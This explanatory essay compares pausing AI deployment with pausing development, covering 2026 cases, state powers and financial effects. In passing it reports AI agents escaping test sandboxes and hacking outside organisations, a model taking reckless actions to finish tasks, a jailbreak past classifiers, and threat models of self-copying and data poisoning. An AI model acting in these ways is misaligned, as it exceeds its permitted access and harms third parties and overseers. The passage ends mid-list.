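# Pausing the deployment of AI systems versus pausing their development: effects on funding, research speed and persuasive AI

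## Where a pause can fall between training and public release

An AI pause is a temporary stop in the development or release of general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). A company may pause by choice or on a government's order. It can do so at several points, but the debate centers on two broad kinds of pause. In a deployment pause, a company temporarily stops giving a model, or a class of models, to people outside the company. In a development pause, it temporarily stops training new models or doing the research that makes them more capable.

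Most proposals concern only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies can build them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life. Stopping sales can therefore affect a large part of the public, far more people than the few research teams directly affected by stopping training.

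### From the first training run to published weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) whenever the model makes a mistake. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model. During pretraining, only the developer's staff have access to it. If a pause comes before pretraining, the model never exists, so nobody can sell, misuse or steal it, and safety researchers can't study it.

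Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a scoring system rewards it for completing them well. The model is still available only inside the company, and a pause here leaves it without much of the skill that customers pay for. This stage has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier gains mostly to larger models and more data, and recent gains increasingly to techniques that developers apply after pretraining and to extra computing power at the moment of use. A rule that limited only the size of pretraining runs would therefore miss a growing part of what makes new models more capable. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made at this stage in the summer of 2026.

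Safety testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators with early access, test whether the model can do dangerous things. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its model Astra had a "critical" level of skill at cyberattack. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met that threshold. Under OpenAI's internal rulebook, a model is critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad statement of the goal. In one assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

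A developer that stops after such a result keeps the capability away from outsiders, but a thief could still copy the weights from its servers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance before deployment does not reliably predict risk in real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including research on the next model. Employees can use the model to write code and run experiments long before customers have access to it. OpenAI had classed internal deployments and reinforcement learning on frontier models as its highest-risk work, because both can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and open networks. A pause must come at this stage or earlier to stop the developer from using the model in its own research.

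In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to selected outside organisations or testers. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more users through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. Pausing before this step removes the risk that a tester misuses the model or gives someone else access, but it also withholds the model from the people best placed to find its faults or use it to repair systems.

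General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public, usually through an app or an API. With this kind of access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. A pause just before general release prevents misuse by the public, but it also prevents all ordinary uses and most sales.

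Some developers go further and release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can then recall the model. Its safeguards are also easier to remove, and users can run it where no one monitors them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a developer who plans to publish the weights has to choose training data and model size with release in mind, because it cannot revise those choices later. A pause that begins after publication comes too late for that model, though it may still affect later ones.

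These steps overlap. While OpenAI prepared one version of Astra for release, it was holding back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions. It restarted the biggest run on 28 August, before the version being prepared was public. A company can be under a deployment pause, a development pause or both at once.

A deployment pause comes after internal deployment, so employees can keep using the model. A strict pause blocks even limited release to chosen testers, while a looser one blocks only general release. A development pause comes earlier and need not take any product off the market.

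### Holding back a model, withdrawing one, banning a use

People who call for a stop on AI products can mean different things. If a company holds back its next model, existing customers keep what they have and miss only the improvement. If it withdraws a model already on sale, every business that built a product on that model has to find a replacement. A ban on a particular use, such as writing attack software or running covert political persuasion campaigns, leaves the model on sale for everything else.

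Astra's launch plan relied on restrictions on use. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, and in the company's own tests it refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get around the rules, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag legitimate activity and slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

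Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), keep these measures apart more carefully than most. They propose that a frontier developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop four activities:

- training that model and similar ones;
- deploying them;
- giving full access to similar models already in use;
- publishing related research.

Other developers, once notified, would do the same, and all would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among companies, a shared auditor or law, though agreements between competitors raise antitrust problems. The third item fails for any model whose weights are already public, so the two researchers ask participating companies not to publish frontier weights at all. They consider it inconsistent to halt a model's development while still allowing its sale.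 Their scheme does not provide for the reverse, a deployment pause, in which sales stop and training continues.

### What the main proposals would stop

The best-known call for a pause concerned training. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to work on shared safety rules. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue.

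The FLI letter did not ask for a pause on releases. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explains that the pause would not cover the use of systems already on the market, and suggests that it could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. It also mentions a separate call for a deployment pause that week, in which the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, a US policy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to stop new GPT releases. That request drew far less attention than the letter.

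Six months later, even people who thought AI might destroy the world disagreed about a pause. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the question, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* (2023). The participants roughly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, monitor the supply of advanced chips to enforce the ban, and either leave smaller models and new applications alone or regulate them more lightly. The participants disagreed on whether this could work, whether it would help, and when to begin and end it.

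Alexander sorted the positions into five. Nobody defended the simple six-month pause of the open letter. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. Some also feared an overhang, meaning unused capacity that builds up during a pause and could make progress jump when it ends. Supporters of a "surgical" pause would wait until just before dangerous AI arrived and then stop for slightly less time than the lead over rivals allowed. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen preferred regulation by an agency that would examine new frontier models much as drug regulators examine medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which might last decades. Nora Belrose opposed any pause and predicted that research would move to secret laboratories and less cautious countries.

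All five positions are about development. Release comes up mainly because the regulator might approve or refuse new models. Manheim was surprised by how misleading the vocabulary had been, and thought many opponents were arguing against something supporters had never suggested.

Other proposals would also pause work that comes before training. *We're Not Ready* (2023) describes an ideal global pause that would halt production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, as well as algorithm research that could significantly raise capabilities. According to the forum LessWrong's *AI Development Pause* page, a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

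*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses "capability restraint", which includes both slowing and stopping AI development. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity. One company can practise restraint alone, by using its lead over competitors to do safety work or by dropping out of the race, and several can practise it together under an agreement or a law. Carlsmith thinks a workable system needs a way to approve further development ("green-lighting") as well as a way to forbid it ("red-lighting"). He expects a series of checks, one at each new level of capability, to work better than a single long pause. He thinks safety research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI, should continue in the meantime, along with harmless applications.

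Carlsmith also roughly estimates when delay is worthwhile. He assumes that a person alive today has about a 0.75 per cent risk of dying each year, and that something other than AI has about a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation's future. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers the danger from uncontrolled AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He finds that easy to achieve for the first few years but doubtful over decades. The calculation assumes a restraint that binds everyone and has no side effects, and Carlsmith stresses that real restraints could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage.

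### Pausing deployment first: the opening cases

One argument for pausing deployment first is that criminals cannot misuse a model that no outsider can reach. Stopping release also takes money away from the race that worries supporters of a pause, because sales help to pay for the next model. A pause on release is easier to check than a pause on training, since any customer can see whether a product is on sale, whereas training takes place inside a data centre. The developer's safety researchers can still study the finished model, which matters a good deal if supporters of the surgical pause in *Pause For Thought* are right that research on controlling AI goes better with more advanced systems to experiment on. A company can also release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them.

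Critics of a deployment pause include both people who would rather pause development and people who want no pause at all. They object that AI systems can be dangerous before they are sold. In the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, with no customer involved. OpenAI warns that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A deployment pause lets that work continue where few outsiders can examine it, and developers can still use their newest model to speed up research on its successor. Meanwhile, the public goes without the model's benefits. A hospital's security team, for instance, could not use it to find weaknesses in the hospital's network.

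## Holding back a finished model: what stops and what continues

In most cases so far, the company that built a model chose to hold it back, usually after tests showed that the model could help people attack computer systems. Outsiders lost access or never got it, while the company's own staff kept using the model. The pause usually ended once the company had safeguards it trusted to catch dangerous requests. There are exceptions to each of these points. In June 2026, for example, the US government made the decision instead of the developer.

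### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The earliest well-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages in other people's names. It published only the smallest version at first, then larger ones over the following months, and looked for signs of abuse in between. It released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI published the weights, it could not have reversed any of these releases.

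No test had shown that GPT-2 was dangerous when OpenAI held it back. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was acting on a general principle of caution about something it did not yet understand. He considers the concern reasonable for its time, although the model proved harmless.

Anthropic had firmer evidence when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In the company's tests, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. The same skill is useful for repairing software and for breaking into it. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was giving the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This was a judgement by the company's leaders. Anthropic noted in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new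 model, that its internal rules on catastrophic risk did not require the restriction. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), thought the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare, and pointed out that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic's employees had been using an early version for six weeks. The company gave them access on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, the first such review it had held. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other tasks, many of which the model carried out as an agent. Staff also used it in research and in training other models. Giving access to partners but not the public did not affect any of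 this work.

Before ending the pause, Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a model less dangerous than Mythos Preview, according to a passage quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, it ended the pause by putting Claude Fable 5 on general release instead of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had similar capabilities but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's employees had a model of roughly this ability 15 weeks before the public did.

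One of those safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and accepted that this would frustrate users. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Much of the work needed to end this kind of pause is on systems around the model, and the model itself may change little.

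### Who stopped Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 stayed on general release for three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

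The bureau used export controls, which normally require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that American customers lost access too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Older Claude models stayed on sale.

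Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak seem less serious, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

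The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, set out the case for the government's concern. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily get around them, releasing Fable 5 created much the same danger. The Center's *AISN #75* adds that this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can currently block every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new frontier model.

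Both arguments have force, and they leave open how bad a jailbreak must be before a release should stop. Anthropic later began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
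- how easily other people could discover it.

By the first criterion, the Amazon jailbreak would score low if Anthropic's tests were right.

The government loosened the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions in a letter to the company. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

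Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it interrupted harmless coding work more often. It is uncertain how far this persuaded the government. Several outlets attributed the change of course to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes this as analysis rather than an official explanation.

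### Astra, its successor and Anthropic's November pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and restricted only its strongest cyber functions, so customers who wanted help with a spreadsheet or a legal draft lost nothing. Restricting some functions sacrifices much less than withholding a whole model, but it is also less secure, because anyone can try to trick the public version into doing forbidden work. Some attempts succeeded even in OpenAI's own tests.

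On 28 September OpenAI said that it was delaying the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

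A classifier that screens users' requests is little help with a fault of this kind, because the request itself may be ordinary. The developer may have to retrain the model, but it can often start from the same base model, the network as pretraining leaves it, so shelving one version need not mean abandoning the work behind it. A simultaneous development pause can delay the repair, though, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

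On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that his company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. In the explanation quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he also mentions a delay in the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Anthropic limited employees' use of that model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This was stricter than its treatment of Mythos Preview, which staff could use widely after a one-day review.

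Johnson links a six-week period to the release delay, but Scripps News and Business Today link it to a separate delay in training the next model. Amodei's wording supports Scripps News and Business Today, because he gave no date for ending the release pause and said only that the classifiers must improve first. Investors seemed untroubled, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

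In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. But he wants developers to be willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of the larger versions | Publication of smaller versions; OpenAI's own research | Fear of fake news, spam and impersonation | Almost nine months, in stages |
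| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Heavy internal use; defensive work by chosen partners | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Nine weeks until the release of Fable 5, a safeguarded model of similar ability |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | All customer access, after a US order against access by foreign nationals | Sale of older Claude models | A jailbreak that raised national security concerns | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June; access returned on 1 July |
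| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Public access to the strongest cyber functions | General release of everything else | "Critical" skill at cyberattack | Open-ended, with access widening in steps |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The planned release | Sale of earlier models | Unauthorised behaviour by a more persistent model | Open-ended, from 28 September |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, autumn 2026 | General release; full internal deployment of one model | Sale of existing models; smaller-scale internal research | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Until the classifiers improve |

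### State powers to block a release

Export controls were an awkward tool for stopping Fable 5. They restrict foreigners' access to technology, and Americans lost the model only because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. A developer that could do so could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals among them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. If many companies follow that advice, the next order of this kind may cut off far fewer users.

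The US government also relies on requests. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer new frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its full public launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that this was not the best process. Such requests have no legal force, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may be reluctant to refuse.

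The European Union has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials can demand documents and evaluate the model, and before making a request they may hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

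This power concerns the European market. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches that market, so the Commission has little control over a model that its maker uses only in-house. It also cannot make a foreign developer keep a model available in Europe. Some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off Fable 5 as a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

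In June 2026 Amodei asked Congress for a power designed for the purpose. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which a US agency must certify before they carry passengers. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattack;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it;
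- automated research that could speed up the first three.

If the results showed unacceptable danger, the government could "block or deter" deployment. Amodei would limit this power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's policy framework of the same title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also reserves the power for cases with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Fable 5 order came later that month, and Anthropic complained that the government had not followed a transparent or fair process.

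The June proposal leaves a gap because loss of control and automated research can both cause trouble inside the developer's own offices, where a ban on deployment would have no effect. By November Amodei had a broader plan, which Business Today reports would let regulators stop either the training or the deployment of a model that fails safety requirements. Scripps News adds that risk assessments would cover models in internal use. Amodei suggested that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was justified, if Congress gave it the authority.

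### Harm that begins inside the developer

The main objection to deployment pauses is that they do nothing about loss of control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills internally when they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's platform. A ban on releasing the agents would not have stopped the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

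Other developers disclosed similar cases over the following weeks. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test of its cyber skills, but Google reported this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries. Outsiders may hear about harm from internal work months later, if at all. Meta's case differs slightly because an outside firm, Irregular, was testing the model when it attacked another company. A strict deployment pause would have kept the model from Irregular, but Meta might then have run the same test itself.

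Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also supports the objection. Its risk update lists six ways in which a model used inside a powerful organisation could cause lasting harm, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. None of them requires a general release. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. During the same period, when the public had no access to the model, staff often gave it more freedom and checked on it less frequently than its predecessors, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The model was usually reliable, but on rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

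Holding a model back can even make this risk harder to judge. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models rested partly on their record after release. The company reasoned that, with so many people using them in so many ways, any consistent harmful goals would have become apparent. A model that only staff and a few partners use generates far less evidence of this kind. Anthropic's programme of rewards for reporting weaknesses also continued to rely on generally available models while Mythos Preview stayed private.

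Supporters of deployment pauses reply that outsiders need access to a model to misuse it, and that keeping it off the market removes the easiest way to get that access. Mowshowitz thinks that a general release would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software, and Anthropic's test results make this fear much more concrete than the worries about GPT-2 were. Internal testing can't replace holding the model back against this danger, because even a model that obeys its user perfectly is dangerous when the user is an attacker.

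A deployment pause also somewhat reduces the risk of losing control of a model. An agent can go wrong on a customer's computers as well as its developer's, and the customer may monitor it less closely. Anthropic's risk update leaves these external cases out of its analysis because withholding Mythos Preview from general use had reduced them so much. The risk inside the developer remains, and it may be the larger share if the developer gives its newest model broad permissions and uses it to build the next one.

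A company can reduce that remaining risk without stopping training by limiting what its staff may do with the model. Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026, when it restricted one model's internal use as well as pausing general release. It also gave evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture almost as much access as an employee has, so some outsiders can examine models that the public cannot yet use.

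## How each kind of pause affects revenue, investment and funding

A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales that would help pay for the next one. A release brings in users, some of whom pay, and investors put in more money because of those payments and the profits they expect later. The company spends much of this revenue and investment on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it needs to train and run models. A deployment pause can therefore slow development too, but the effect may not come soon because some of these steps take years.

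A simple sum describes a developer's budget over any period:

spending = revenue + outside capital

Outside capital covers loans, newly sold shares, and money that investors put in earlier and the company has not yet spent.

A deployment pause reduces revenue within weeks, because customers who would have paid for the new model keep their old plan or buy elsewhere. It affects outside funding later, when the company next asks investors for money and has weaker sales to show. A development pause doesn't affect revenue at first, because existing products stay on sale. The company loses revenue months later, when the delayed model would have reached customers. But investors look ahead, so a development pause can lower the company's share price on the day it is announced. The lower price affects the company's funding only when it next sells shares or borrows.

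### What developers earn, raise and owe

Anthropic's run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

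Both companies hold far more of their investors' money than they earn in a quarter. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, which rose to $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Within days it had raised about three and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

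Anthropic had not been short of cash before that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised from investors and $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but he attributes it to an accounting rule under which the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares rose with the company's value. Its cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion at the end of the third quarter, though it loses much more money than Anthropic.

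AI companies have these reserves, but they have also committed to buying enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the figure for the year before, according to Prothom Alo. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due within a year of 30 September. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Even Google, with its large advertising business, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

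Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's summary, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements. A deployment pause slows growth without reducing the company's fixed costs.

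### A three-month hold compared with a full withdrawal

In an invented example, a company has revenue of $5 billion a month, a run rate of $60 billion, and that revenue is growing by 10 per cent a month. The company holds back all new models for three months. Its existing models still attract some customers, so its growth slows to 5 per cent a month rather than stopping.

Without the hold, the company would earn $5.5 billion in the first month, $6.05 billion in the second and about $6.66 billion in the third. With the hold, it would earn $5.25 billion, $5.51 billion and $5.79 billion. The difference over the three months is about $1.7 billion, or about 2 per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. The table also shows two harsher cases.

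| What happens for three months | Revenue ($ million) | Loss compared with 10 per cent growth ($ million) | Loss as a share of $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 10 per cent a month | 18,205 | 0 | 0 |
| New models held back; growth of 5 per cent a month | 16,551 | 1,654 | 2 per cent |
| New models held back; no growth | 15,000 | 3,205 | 4 per cent |
| Every model withdrawn | 0 | 18,205 | 22 per cent |

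The cost of a short hold depends mostly on what customers do after it ends. By the third month, revenue is 13 per cent lower than it would have been. If growth then returns to 10 per cent a month but the company never closes that gap, it loses another $12.9 billion over the following nine months. If waiting customers all sign up as soon as the new model appears, it loses almost nothing more.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer can grow quickly while withholding its best model. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview for most of the second quarter of 2026. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Combined with the third-quarter growth figure, this implies revenue of a little under $5 billion in the first quarter and about $11.5 billion in the second. Revenue therefore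 more than doubled in the quarter of the hold and grew more slowly afterwards.

Still, revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's safety announcements, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. Mowshowitz links the slower third quarter to models that customers liked less, problems with Fable's data-retention rules and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a developer's sales depend heavily on how its models compare with what rivals are selling at the time, so a company should lose more sales when it alone holds back a model than when all its rivals must do the same.

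OpenAI is a less encouraging comparison. Its growth went from rapid to roughly zero for two months in the autumn, and the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal mainly blamed the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2. This was not a deployment pause, since OpenAI had released the model, but it shows what can happen to sales when a company has nothing new that customers want and its rivals do. On that evidence, the no-growth row of the table is at least as realistic as the row above it.

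Withdrawing every model is much more severe than holding back new ones. The invented company loses all $18.2 billion of its expected revenue, 11 times as much, and still has to pay for its compute. At Anthropic's scale, those payments come to about $5.9 billion a month over the coming year. Anthropic could cover them for some time, since the money it had before its flotation and the money it raised add up to roughly $249 billion. But another $830 billion falls due after the first year, and customers who have rebuilt their products around another supplier may not return. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was milder, because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout.

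### When investors change their minds about the long run

Lost revenue is easy to count, but a change in what investors expect can cost more. In principle, a company is worth the sum of its future profits, each reduced according to how long investors must wait for it:

value = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P₁ is the profit expected in the first year, P₂ in the second, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors demand. If a pause delays every future profit by the same fraction of a year, d, the value falls by a factor of (1 + r)ᵈ.

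At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a three-month delay lowers a company's value by about 2.4 per cent, and a six-week delay by about 1.1 per cent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its flotation price, counting stock options and similar securities, shareholders would have paper losses of $35 billion and $16 billion. The company itself loses only on the shares it sells. If it planned to raise $81 billion, the three-month delay would cost it about $1.9 billion, close to the revenue lost in the example.

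Now suppose that investors expect long-run profits to be 30 per cent lower, perhaps because they think regulators will keep the strongest models off the market indefinitely or a rival will win the company's customers for good. The same sale of shares would then raise $24 billion less, about 15 times the revenue lost in the three-month hold. One short pause is unlikely to change expectations that much, but a pause with no clear end, or the first of many, could, even if it cost little revenue at first.

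The conditions for ending a pause matter to investors as well as to safety researchers. If a company says it will release a model once its classifiers reach a stated standard, investors can estimate the delay and its financial cost. Both are harder to estimate when a government orders a pause without publishing criteria for ending it.

### Whether investors need to see a product

The argument that a deployment pause slows development depends on investors wanting to see products in use before they pay for more compute. The usual evidence is that investment in AI rose steeply in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Software developers could already pay for access to similar language models, but those models had attracted much less attention, which suggests that the public product convinced investors where research results had not. However, models were also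 improving quickly, and some of the money would probably have come anyway.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expects companies to increase their compute in steps, deploying products after each investment to see what they earn before deciding whether to invest more. Going straight to a thousand times as much compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, so an investor who overestimated demand would lose a fortune. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

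Each step also takes longer as the sums get larger. Epoch AI estimates the time between planning an investment and being able to use it:

- less than $30 million rents existing chips, with almost no wait;
- $30 million to $1 billion buys chips, in about half a year;
- $3 billion builds a data centre, in one to two years;
- $10 billion to $30 billion builds a very large data centre or a power plant, in two to three years;
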